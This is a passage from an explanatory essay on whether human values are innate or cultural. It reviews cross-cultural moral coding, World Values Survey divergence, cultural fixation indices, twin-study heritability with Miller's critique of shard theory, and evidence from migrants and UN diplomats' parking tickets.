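| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (by machine, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
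| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

In the 60 original societies, the automated word search flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, but human coders had found family values in only 110 of them. Some overcounting is unsurprising, because "clan" is on the word list and a paragraph can mention a clan without praising loyalty to it. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the word counts are similar in the original and added societies, so the true figures are probably similar too. That is reasonable, but the result for 256 societies still depends on the hand coding of 60.

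The low figure for fairness in the hand coding also depends on a narrow definition, and a looser one would have made fairness look far more widespread. Curry and colleagues counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. Their independent coder at first counted sharing in general, which is often praised in the archive, and found it in 148 paragraphs that the other two coders had left out.

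Alfano and colleagues also read some of the flagged paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. Some Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. One ethnographer of the Navajo wrote that they believed every debt must be repaid, while another wrote that they gave help freely and felt no obligation to return it. Alfano and colleagues think such cases mostly show one of the seven values competing with another, as when daring outweighs respect for property. This explanation works less well for the !Kung, although they may admire other kinds of courage.

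### Whose property?

Among the Bedouin, a man could be proud of stealing his enemy's cattle. If he also condemned stealing from a neighbour, his society would count as one that respects property, which the coders' instructions defined as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in whether men, women, children or chiefs could own land, movable goods or other people. If they had coded for these narrower rules, they would have found each one in fewer societies.

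Suppose a society has to decide whether each of those four kinds of owner may own each of those three kinds of thing. That makes 12 yes-or-no questions and 4,096 possible systems of property. All but the one in which nobody may own anything could be described as respecting property. Someone who helps an enslaved woman escape is a thief under some of these systems and a rescuer under others. Describing any real system would take far more than 12 questions, because real systems have rules about inheritance, debts, grazing and much else. The Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea had a rule against taking another man's dog to hunt, according to an ethnography that Alfano and colleagues quote.

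Similarly, a society can value fairness and teach its members to divide rewards either equally or in proportion to work. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on Curry and colleagues' article, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

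Societies also have to decide what to do when two values conflict. Another commentator, the philosopher David Wong, mentions that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should do what is right even against his father's wishes. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, but their method couldn't measure this. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so a full ranking takes about 12 bits to specify, and more if it changes with the circumstances.

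It is also unclear whether the seven values are innate. Curry and colleagues attribute morality to "instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions", and Bloom complained that they don't say which parts come from which. If every society faces the same problems of cooperation, people could have invented the same solutions many times. Whether innate or invented, the broad values would add little to K(C|D), the extra information needed for culture. Most of that information would be in the rules about dogs, cattle and sheep.

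### What people say they value

Surveys ask individuals directly about their values, so they can measure how strongly people hold a value and how much they disagree. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten types of value by the goal each serves, including security, achievement, conformity, benevolence (caring for the people close to you) and self-direction (thinking and acting independently). In his theory, some types are compatible and others conflict, so a person who cares a lot about conformity will tend to care less about self-direction. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) assessed this theory with 97 samples from 44 countries. Some of the structure may be a matter of logic, since it is hard to obey others and act independently at the same time.

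The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable they consider divorce or cheating on taxes, for example, and which qualities children should learn. It began in 1981 and has questioned about 450,000 people in 105 countries, according to *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the answers to place countries on a map with two dimensions, described in *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from a concern with economic and physical security to a concern with equality, the environment and having a say in decisions.

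People in different countries have broadly similar priorities. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed two of Schwartz's questionnaires, one answered in 67 countries and the other in 19, along with World Values Survey data from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries in these data, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important almost everywhere. Only conformity showed the pattern you would expect if each country had its own shared view.

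Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, measured how much values differ between groups, using answers to hundreds of survey questions in 76 countries, mostly from the World Values Survey. Differences between ethnic groups within a country accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in answers. Differences between countries accounted for about five times as much, or very roughly 5–10%. On a typical question, then, two people from the same country disagree nearly as much as two people from different countries.

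But countries differ much more on some questions than on the typical one. Jackson and Medvedev report that, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australians gave divorce an average rating of 0.74 and Pakistanis 0.15 in each country's latest survey. For homosexuality, the latest averages were 0.74 in Canada and 0.44 in Hong Kong. Obedience was mentioned as an important quality in children by 49% of Pakistanis and 18% of Australians. This gap fits the exception that Fischer and Schwartz found for conformity. Countries with similar mixes of religions also had more similar values, even after Jackson and Medvedev accounted for wealth and distance.

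One reason for the contrast is that Schwartz's values are very general. A mother in Lahore and a mother in Melbourne might both say that family matters a great deal and still react very differently to a daughter's divorce. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fischer and Schwartz also found broad consensus in the World Values Survey. *Moral Universalism* surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how people should treat those they have different relationships with, a topic more specific than Schwartz's values but more general than reactions to a divorce. Views varied a lot within and between countries, which fits the earlier evidence that societies differ in how widely they extend their moral concerns.

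### The cultural fixation index

Geneticists measure how different two populations are with the fixation index, or F_ST, which is the variance between the populations divided by the total variance. In the Nautilus interview *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna explains it with eye colour. If everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in the other has brown eyes, all the variation is between the populations and the index is 1. If both populations have the same mixture of eye colours, the index is 0.

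Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, apply the same calculation to surveys, with questions in place of genes and answers in place of genetic variants. For a question with separate answers, such as yes or no, they describe it as

F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T,

where H_T is how often two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is how often two people from the same group do.

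On the question about obedience, two random Australians disagree 29.5% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82) and two random Pakistanis 50.0% of the time. With equal weight for each country, H_g is about 39.8%. In the combined population, 33.5% of people mention obedience, so H_T is about 44.6% and the index is (44.6 − 39.8) / 44.6, or about 0.11. Pakistanis are nearly three times as likely as Australians to mention obedience, but 89% of the variance is within the two countries. Even when the figure is only 5–10%, countries can differ enough that anyone who moved between them would quickly notice.

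In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath calculated the index for neighbouring countries from World Values Survey answers and found it was much higher than the genetic index for neighbouring populations. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, put the cultural figures at about ten times the genetic ones. The usual explanation is that migrants bring their genes with them but often adopt local customs. Richerson et al. (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, also point to conformity bias, and to the punishment of unusual behaviour, which can keep almost any norm in place.

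This makes it less likely that genes explain most of the differences between neighbouring peoples. Genes could still explain most of the difference in a particular value, because the genetic index is an average and a few genes could differ much more than the rest. The cultural index also captures more than culture because, as Muthukrishna and colleagues point out, people's answers reflect their genes and personal experience as well as what they have learned from others. If one country is much poorer than its neighbour, that alone could affect how its people answer.

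Handley and Mathew calculated the index for norms much more specific than those in most surveys. They asked 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, about 49 norms on matters such as cattle raids, punishment and family life. The index ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between pairs of these peoples, and was never higher than 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people.

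The figures for the four peoples are around ten times the 1–2% that Desmet and colleagues found between ethnic groups within countries. Part of the gap is probably due to more detailed questions about norms. People with different rules are less likely to agree on when a warrior may take cattle than on whether family is important. The groups studied also differ. The Kenyan peoples compete for pasture and sometimes raid one another, while Desmet and colleagues averaged over dozens of countries and, in much of Latin America, had to define ethnicity by race. Asking the same people both sets of questions would be a better test.

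### Values since 1981

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether countries' values are becoming more alike, in which case the differences in these surveys might be left over from a time when people had less contact. They used 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in every wave, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers became more spread out on 27 of the 40 questions.

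Differences between countries' values grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread of countries' views increased by 141% on homosexuality, 94% on prostitution and 61% on euthanasia. In the first surveys, 39% of Australians mentioned obedience as an important quality in children, compared with 32% of Pakistanis. Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while average views in Asia and Africa changed little.

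Jackson and Medvedev found the same trend in 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so the survey's addition of countries over time doesn't fully explain it. In that group, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but not clearly after that, and the broader data also suggest that divergence has slowed. The data end in 2022, so they can't show whether it has since stopped or reversed.

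Over the same period, values became more alike among countries in the same part of the world. Wealth was still the best predictor of which countries had similar values, but it didn't have the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. If prosperity led people everywhere to the same values, you would expect the gap to shrink or at least stay the same. Hong Kong's return to Chinese rule in 1997 may have played a part, so this one case is only suggestive. Jackson and Medvedev say the causal role of wealth is still unknown.

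### What all countries may have learned

A low share of variance between countries doesn't show that culture matters little, because the index can't distinguish a value that everyone inherits genetically from one that everyone has learned. Like the village code described earlier, a norm that every country has learned explains none of the differences between them. World religions, schools and trade have spread many norms far beyond where they began. Hardly anyone today would say in a survey that slavery is acceptable, although many societies accepted it a few centuries ago and people have had to learn otherwise.

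Some of the variance within a country is cultural too. A Catholic and a communist in the same Italian town may have learned their values from different people, but the index counts their disagreement as variation within Italy. As in the economic games, random variation in people's answers also makes the share of variance between groups look smaller than it is.

Surveys, like the children's choice between two trays, record very little of what each person has learned. A survey of forty questions with ten possible answers each yields at most 133 bits per person.

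## What twin studies can and cannot say about culture

Most disagreement about values is between people who live in the same country, and often between people who grew up on the same street. Twin studies are the main way to find out whether these differences are associated with genes, family or something else. They usually find that genes explain more of these differences than the family a person grew up in, so people often cite them against the view that values come from culture.

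### Comparing two kinds of twins

Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal (dizygotic, or DZ) twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, like other siblings. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins agree about the death penalty more than fraternal twins do, their greater genetic similarity is the likely reason.

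The standard model divides the variance in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. A is the heritability. C is the shared environment, or whatever non-genetic influence makes children raised in one family alike. E is everything else, including private experience, accidents of development and errors of measurement. Let rMZ and rDZ be the correlations between twins of each kind, where 0 means that twins are no more alike than strangers and 1 means that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so

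rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, and the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ.

In one large American sample, opinions on the death penalty correlated at 0.56 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. That puts the genetic share of the variation (A) at 0.32, the shared-environment share (C) at 0.24, and the remainder (E) at 0.44. For party affiliation the correlations were 0.55 and 0.48, so A was only 0.14 and C was 0.41. Identical twins were about equally alike on both questions, but fraternal twins were nearly as alike as identical twins in party affiliation, which genes can't easily explain.

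The formulas can go wrong in both directions. For opinions on pacifism, the same sample gave correlations of 0.34 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, which makes C −0.04, though a share of variance can't be negative. This could be chance, but Byrnes's *Heritability* (2025), an introductory essay, gives another possible reason. If some genes affect a trait only in combination, fraternal twins will be less alike than the model assumes, because they share about half their genes but only about a quarter of pairs of genes. The formulas then make A too high and C too low.

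Couples who resemble each other cause the opposite error. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.45 between the mothers and fathers of German twins in right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. If people choose partners who are genetically similar to them in a trait, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. Suppose genes account for 60% of the variance in a trait and families for none, but fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant genetic variation instead of 50%. The correlations will be 0.60 for identical twins and 0.36 for fraternal twins, and the formulas will give an A of 0.48 and a C of 0.12, wrongly attributing 12% of the variance to families instead of genes.

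A common objection to twin studies is that parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. *Heritability* points out that this is a problem only if parents do so because they know the twins are identical. If two identical boys are both stubborn and their parents are strict with both, the boys' genes helped to cause the strictness, and its effects count as part of heritability by definition. Researchers have also studied twins whose parents were wrong about whether the twins were identical. According to the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, whose book the essay discusses, these tests generally support the method, though not well enough to trust heritability estimates to the second decimal place.

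### Values, politics and religion

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, and shared environment generally had a weaker effect than genes. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range is too wide to be much use for any particular value, and it leaves out estimates that researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

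Results for political attitudes are similar. The political scientists Christopher Dawes and Aaron Weinschenk, quoted in The New York Times' *How Much Do Your Genes Shape Your Politics?*, put the heritability of political ideology at about 40%. In the studies that Kandler and colleagues summarise, genes accounted for 30% to 50% of the variance in authoritarianism and the shared environment for 10% to 30%. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, genes accounted for about 30% on average and the shared environment for about 10%. *The winding roads to adulthood* reports a heritability of 53% for young adults' concern about the environment, which few people would have recognised as a cause three generations ago.

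Trust may be an exception. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014) found almost no genetic influence on it in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*. However, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that trust between people shares genetic influences with political attitudes, which implies that trust has some. The two studies may have measured different kinds of trust.

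The shared environment has much more influence on which group a person belongs to. Byrnes cites research that found it strongly affects religious affiliation and whether Americans identify as Republicans or Democrats, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. He suggests that people pick up a default in childhood and often never change it, as with a regional accent, so each party can include many kinds of people. *Is There a "Party" in your genes?*, by Hatemi, Alford and colleagues, similarly found that genes had little if any influence on which party people identified with, but a large influence on how strongly they did so.

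Families can affect how religious people are, as well as which religion they identify with. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* surveyed 2,237 Danish twins and found high correlations for both identical and fraternal pairs on most questions about religion, which suggests that the shared environment has a large influence. It also notes that in several other studies, family influence on religiousness was strongest early in life, and genes mattered more as people got older.

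Even C includes more than what parents teach. Kandler and colleagues also surveyed the twins' parents and other siblings, 1,440 families in all, which let them divide up the environment more finely. Some of the resemblance in both attitudes came from surroundings that only the twins shared. For authoritarianism, this influence was negligible among 15-year-olds but significant among adults in their twenties. The researchers suggest that twins may discuss politics with each other and have the same friends, which are cultural influences that don't come from the parents.

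Parents can also pass on an attitude through both genes and upbringing. A strict father may give his daughter genes that incline her towards authoritarianism and also bring her up in a home that encourages it. After correction for measurement error, this overlap made up 17% of the variance in authoritarianism, and assigning that share to either genes or upbringing alone would be arbitrary.

### Miller's objection to shard theory

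In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used results like these to argue against shard theory. He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory because it starts with a few crude rewards and attributes everything else to learning. He argued that if the theory were right, differences in adult values should come mostly from upbringing and experience. But many values, including abstract political and religious ones, are moderately heritable, and family environment often explains little of the variation.

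Miller added that the heritability of many traits rises with age. For intelligence, he cites estimates of about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. If genes merely set up a reward system before birth and experience took over, one might expect heritability to fall with age. Many heritable traits, such as sexual jealousy and parenting style, also appear late. Brain scans show genetic influence across the cortex, which shard theory describes as starting out more or less randomly wired.

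Miller also rejected Turner's argument that genes can't refer to learned concepts. He said evolution only had to keep the genetic variants that happened to build better-working brains, as it did with hearts and retinas, without ever having to find the concept of death in anyone's brain.

Pope replied, as he later did to Filan, that genes can cause such differences through the reward circuits. People have bred foxes to be tame, for example, which would have been impossible if all foxes had found the same things rewarding. He also thought the theory should predict rising heritability, because the reward circuits keep working throughout life. A newly created reinforcement learning program acts at random, and the longer it trains, the more its behaviour depends on the reward it was given.

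Byrnes made the same point with an imaginary girl called Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. If she has a sheltered childhood and never hears such ideas, she won't be an authoritarian child. By adulthood she will have met more people and read more books, and will probably have come across some ideas that suit her. Her genes then predict her politics better than they did when she was ten. (Kandler and colleagues expected to find this pattern between the ages of about 15 and 27, but the genetic share of neither attitude rose significantly. Their age groups may have been too small to detect a rise.)

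Byrnes also explained how people can have heritable preferences without a gene for each one. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour and thousands of other things. Nobody has a gene for liking the Charles River, but genes may affect a person's sense of beauty, which could combine with an experience such as a first kiss on the river bank to make them like it. He guessed that describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions of lines of pseudocode, compared with thousands for the innate circuitry.

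Pope said that Turner's argument is about limits on the routes evolution can take, like the limits chemistry places on how a cell can work. It doesn't imply that complex adaptations are impossible. Miller's comparison with the heart is also weaker than it looks, because a preference about cousins, unlike a heart, has to refer to something the person learned after birth.

Miller also argued that genes needn't encode what every child is sure to encounter. They needn't specify how solid objects behave, because every child will handle some, just as they needn't supply the oxygen that lungs require to grow properly. He thought it misleading to call this just learning, since the genes have adapted to use those regularities. This is a good reason not to credit culture with everything that genes leave out, but it applies less well to rules about marriage, which vary between societies, than to things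 like gravity.

Miller's evidence rules out a theory in which everyone has identical rewards and only experience differs, but Pope didn't hold that theory. The evidence doesn't show whether values come from many innate drives or a few. A heritability of 50% could come from thousands of separate innate preferences, or from small differences in how much people mind disapproval. Miller himself said that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how a trait develops.

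### Two societies and one norm

One commenter on Miller's argument objected that twin studies nearly always take place within one culture, so they don't measure how culture shifts the average level of a trait.

Suppose two societies of equal size differ on whether adults must obey their parents. On a scale of agreement, one society averages 20 and the other 80. Within each society, the variance is 100, and scores correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. A researcher who studies either society alone will estimate the genetic share of variance (A) at 0.50 and the shared-environment share (C) at 0, and may conclude that upbringing has no effect on the norm.

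Now suppose the researcher pools the two societies. The overall average is 50, and each society's average is 30 points away from it, which adds 30² = 900 to the variance and brings the total to 1,000. Both twins in a pair live in the same society, so the extra 900 also adds to the resemblance between twins, whether identical or fraternal. In the table, covariance is the part of the variance that twins share, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the total variance.

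| | Each society alone | Both societies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 100 | 1,000 |
| Covariance of identical twins | 50 | 950 |
| Covariance of fraternal twins | 25 | 925 |
| rMZ | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| rDZ | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Heritability has fallen from 50% to 5%, although nobody's genes, upbringing or opinions have changed. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations.

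If both societies had averaged 80, pooling them would have changed nothing. Like the villagers' shared code, a norm that everyone holds adds no variance, no matter how much teaching it took to establish.

Real societies rarely differ as much as these two. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* found that about 20% of the variance in how religious people say they are lies between countries or regions, compared with 90% in the example. With 20% between countries, if A were 0.50 and C were 0 within every country, pooling the countries would give an A of about 0.40 and a C of about 0.20. For a typical survey question, with 5% to 10% of the variance between countries, heritability would hardly change. So the narrowness of twin samples can't account for most of the heritability they find, at least for the general attitudes that surveys ask about. Very specific norms, such as which cousin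 one may marry, could be much closer to the example.

A large C in a pooled sample wouldn't prove that culture was responsible, either. If the two societies also differed genetically, both twins in every pair would share their society's ancestry, and the formulas would count its effect as shared environment. People who move between cultures provide a better test.

### Influences that reach everyone or no one

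The same problem arises inside a single society. Nearly everyone has two arms because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because most of the variation comes from accidents. *Heritability* makes the corresponding point about upbringing. An influence that reaches almost every child in a population, or almost none, can have a very large effect on people and still contribute almost nothing to C.

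Twin studies can't detect the parts of a culture that its members agree on. Schooling, a common language and a country's laws reach almost everyone. Parents in Ohio differ in how they discipline their twins, but all the twins grow up where the law forbids slavery and people expect to choose their own husbands and wives.

Twin and adoption studies provide almost no evidence about the effects of influences that reach almost no one. Byrnes gives the example of David Burns, a well-known therapist who says he can often relieve severe depression in one long session. A child Burns adopted might learn to manage her emotions unusually well for life, but hardly any parents have his skills. The studies are equally uninformative about new technologies or unprecedented ways of raising children.

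Adoption studies avoid some of the problems with twin studies, since adoptive parents don't pass on their genes, and they also often find that the home has little effect on adult personality. But they have a similar limit, because most compare homes of the same social class in the same country. Byrnes notes that the effects are larger when children move from a very poor country to a rich one, and that severe malnutrition clearly does lasting harm. The small values of C apply to the fairly ordinary homes that researchers have studied.

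### Genes that work through other people

Heritability can also include effects that culture produces. Byrnes quotes an example that Turkheimer borrows from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society despises children with red hair. Their mothers don't feed them properly, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them, so they grow up with low scores on intelligence tests. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low scores. Identical twins would share the same hair color and receive similar treatment, while fraternal twins often wouldn't, so a twin study would correctly find that the scores were heritable.

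Turkheimer uses the story to show how misleading such a correlation can be. Byrnes says the genes really are a cause, but act through other people. The twin data would be the same under either description, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know where the children's troubles come from. If the prejudice disappeared, the heritability would fall without any change in the genes. An engineer who copied the children's biology but left out the prejudice wouldn't reproduce the result.

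Values could become heritable in the same way. Suppose people in some society expect tall boys to lead and short boys to obey. Tall boys might then grow up to value authority more, and genes for height would predict attitudes to authority, but only because of that society's expectations.

*Genes and Politics* applies a similar argument to political attitudes. It proposes that identical twins agree more than fraternal twins because the same surroundings affect them more similarly, but that the surroundings determine what they agree about. Identical twin sisters who are both keen to fit in might become devout in one town and radical in another. On this view, conservatism could be 40% heritable even if culture supplied all of its content.

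Studies that measure DNA directly show that much of the statistical link between genes and a trait can come from the family. Researchers combine the small statistical effects of many DNA variants into a "polygenic score" for each person. In one very large study that Turkheimer describes, these scores accounted for 13% of the variance in how much education people had, but only 3% after the researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the figure fell only from 34% to 28%. Educated parents pass on their genes, but also books, money and the expectation that their children will go to university. Education is unusual, since the effect of shared environment (C) is also high for it in twin and adoption studies.

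Families can also transmit culture in a pattern that looks just like genetic inheritance. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, models that compare many kinds of relatives can't separate the two if parents pass on a cultural trait as strongly as they would a genetic one. To tell them apart, researchers need data from separated families, such as those of adopted or fostered children.

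### How heritability changes with society

If culture determines which genetic differences matter, heritability should change when culture does. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*, argue that heritability depends on factors such as how fast new practices spread, how many cultural subgroups a society has and how much it tolerates unusual behaviour. They also argue that researchers overlook this because most samples come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

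A 2020 draft of the article explains the idea with skin cancer. People of European descent in Australia have pale skin that suits a cloudier climate, and they get more skin cancer than Aboriginal Australians. If everyone carefully wore hats and sunscreen, genes for pale skin would predict cancer less well, and the disease would look less genetic. Uchiyama and colleagues call this masking. A gene that protects against parasites may also predict children's intelligence where parasites are common, but not where doctors have got rid of them.

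Tolerance could affect the heritability of values and customs in a similar way. Where everyone has to attend church, genes that affect how much people enjoy it will make little difference to attendance. Once people can stay at home on Sundays, those who enjoy church will go more often than those who don't, and attendance will become more heritable. A rise in heritability would then be a sign that a norm had weakened.

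American party identification may be a real example. *The Importance of Context in the Genetic Transmission of U.S. Party Identification* found that party identification was heritable among twins in Minnesota around the 2008 election, although data from the late 1980s had suggested otherwise. The proposed explanation is that the parties had moved apart ideologically. When both parties contained liberals and conservatives, someone with conservative inclinations could comfortably support her parents' party, whichever it was. As the parties polarised, ideology, which was already heritable, better predicted which party a person would join. This fits the genetic correlation between party and ideology in the Minnesota data, but comparing two twin samples can't establish what caused the change.

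The journal printed 29 commentaries on Uchiyama and colleagues' article. Some commentators doubted that heritability was worth keeping as a measure. One commentary was titled "Measuring heritability: Why bother?", and another called changes in heritability "unpredictable and of limited use". Other commentators wanted a clearer idea of what counts as a cultural trait. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) was more sympathetic and agreed that better measurements of culture could help reveal how genes affect behaviour.

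The 2020 draft also claimed that behaviour genetics "systematically" inflates heritability by neglecting culture. This goes too far if it implies that heritability has one true value. In the example of the two societies, 50% is the right figure for explaining why neighbours disagree, and 5% is right for comparing people across both societies. It would be a mistake to use the 50% figure for the wider comparison.

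### Choosing among the norms on offer

Twin and adoption studies provide good evidence against one common picture of culture, in which parents mould the adults their children become. Within a rich country, how someone's adoptive parents behaved usually predicts very little about that person's adult personality. Genes and upbringing together also leave a lot unexplained. Even identical twins raised together often disagree, and Byrnes reports that researchers have had little success tracing such differences to anything measurable, such as different friends or different treatment by parents. Some of the unexplained variation is luck, and some comes from people answering the same question differently on different days.

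C does not measure culture. Two sisters in Lahore may hear the same sermons, watch the same films and have the same aunts, yet only one may become devout. Both have drawn on their culture, but the difference between them counts towards A or E. Children also choose whom to copy, as in Byrnes's observation about teenagers, and if genes influence those choices, values learned from other people can still be heritable.

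Parents matter more when an option is rare. Byrnes gives the example of Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. An average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living there as an adult, but the chance is much higher for someone who grew up there, because she knows the town exists and what living there is like. The same is probably true of an unusual faith or an obscure moral cause, since few people become Quakers without ever having met one. Parents matter less for traits like vanity or dishonesty, because nearly everyone discovers that it is possible to be vain or dishonest, whatever their parents do.

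Suppose young women each join one of eight religious communities. Twin studies might find that the choice is highly heritable, but recording one woman's choice takes only three bits of information, far fewer than describing what any of the communities teaches about marriage, food and the dead.

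## Values of migrants, adoptees and divided populations

Migration separates the influence of a society's culture from that of its members' ancestry, which twin studies can't do. When a family moves from Bangladesh to London, the children keep their parents' genes and hear much of what their parents believe, but they have British schools, wages and neighbours. If they grow up with values closer to those of other Londoners, a difference in genes can't explain the change. If people from many countries live in one city under the same laws and still behave differently, their current surroundings can't easily explain why.

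Circumstances can also change what people do without their copying anyone, as in the "evoked culture" mentioned earlier. A woman in London might have fewer children than her mother had in Bangladesh only because flats are small and childcare is expensive. If she had instead learned from other people to think that a small family is better, that would be cultural transmission. The two are hard to tell apart, so researchers look for cases where people face the same incentives but have different pasts.

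### Free parking in Manhattan

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make United Nations diplomats in New York pay their parking tickets. In about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to measure how willing officials from 149 countries were to break rules for their own convenience when there was no punishment.

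Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid parking tickets a year each, Egypt's 141, Pakistan's 70 and Italy's 15. Those from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had none. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption had more unpaid tickets, even after Fisman and Miguel controlled for region, national income and officials' pay. Scarce parking near some missions probably doesn't explain the differences, since 87% of the missions were within a mile of the UN. But the raw correlation between corruption rankings and unpaid tickets was weak, at about 0.18 in size, and Kuwait, which had the highest average, did not rank as especially corrupt. The count also leaves out paid tickets. Diplomats from Malaysia, Oman and Turkey often parked illegally but paid their fines.

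In autumn 2002 New York City began to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98%. Kuwaiti diplomats went from 249 violations each per year to 0.15. Their values presumably didn't change that autumn. Almost all diplomats behaved alike once the penalty was serious, so the years without enforcement are more informative about values.

However, the diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was largest among those from less corrupt countries. They may have gradually noticed that nothing happened to offenders, or picked up their colleagues' attitude.

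The diplomats clearly brought some influence from home, but it may not have been a norm about following rules. A foreign ministry might discipline an envoy who embarrassed it, and the city's records wouldn't show that incentive. Fisman and Miguel's working paper *Cultures of Corruption* also found more violations among diplomats from countries where the public had a less favourable view of the United States, so some of them may have respected parking rules in general but not American ones. Diplomats from different countries also differ in ancestry, so the comparison can't rule out genes, though it would be surprising if genes explained much of the difference in parking violations.

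### The daughters of immigrants

Children of immigrants are a better test than diplomats because they have lived in the new country all their lives. Fogli and Fernandez (2009), in *Culture*, studied married women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 American census who were born in the United States to foreign-born fathers. They tested whether a woman's working hours and number of children depended on how much women worked and how many children they had in her father's country around 1950. Italian beliefs about what wives should do might affect a woman in Chicago in 1970 if her family had passed them on, but wages and childcare in Italy in 1950 could hardly do so.

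Both links appeared even among women who lived in the same metropolitan area and had similar education and similarly educated husbands. The daughters had about 0.22 more children on average for each additional child per woman in their father's country.

Gay (2023), in a replication also titled *Culture*, rebuilt the sample of nearly 6,800 women and got almost the same results. He then repeated the analysis on two other samples from the same census. The result for children held up in both, at about 0.16, but the result for work did not. In the original sample, an extra ten percentage points of women in the labour force in the father's country went with about 46 more minutes of work a week. In the other two, it went with 19 and 16 minutes, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. With all three samples combined, the figure was 27 minutes and reliably different from zero. The original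 sample seems to have overstated the link by chance. The result for children also has a weakness, since it lost statistical significance in the original sample when Gay left out women with Mexican fathers.

Later data point the same way. *The transmission of women's fertility, human capital, and work orientation* (2013) used surveys from 1995 to 2011 and found that immigrants' daughters resembled the immigrant generation in how many children they had, how long they studied and how much they worked. For children and work, the mother's country of origin generally had a larger effect than the father's. This difference helps with one of the method's main problems, that families pass on genes and norms together. A daughter gets about half her genes from each parent, so a purely genetic explanation would predict roughly equal effects from the two countries, whereas a mother's example could easily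 influence her more than a father's. Even so, a daughter whose mother and aunts live nearby may have more children because these relatives help with childcare, which would be an incentive as much as a belief.

Emigrants also choose to leave, and they probably differ from the people who stay. A Turkish father who moved to Detroit may have had unusual views for a Turk, so the Turkish average may not reflect what he taught his daughter. Economists have usually assumed that such mismatches make culture look less important than it is. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2025), in *Migration and the epidemiological approach*, argue that they can also make culture look more important than it is when researchers rely on self-reported ancestry. After 1970, American censuses stopped asking where people's parents were born, so many researchers have had to use self-reported ancestry instead.

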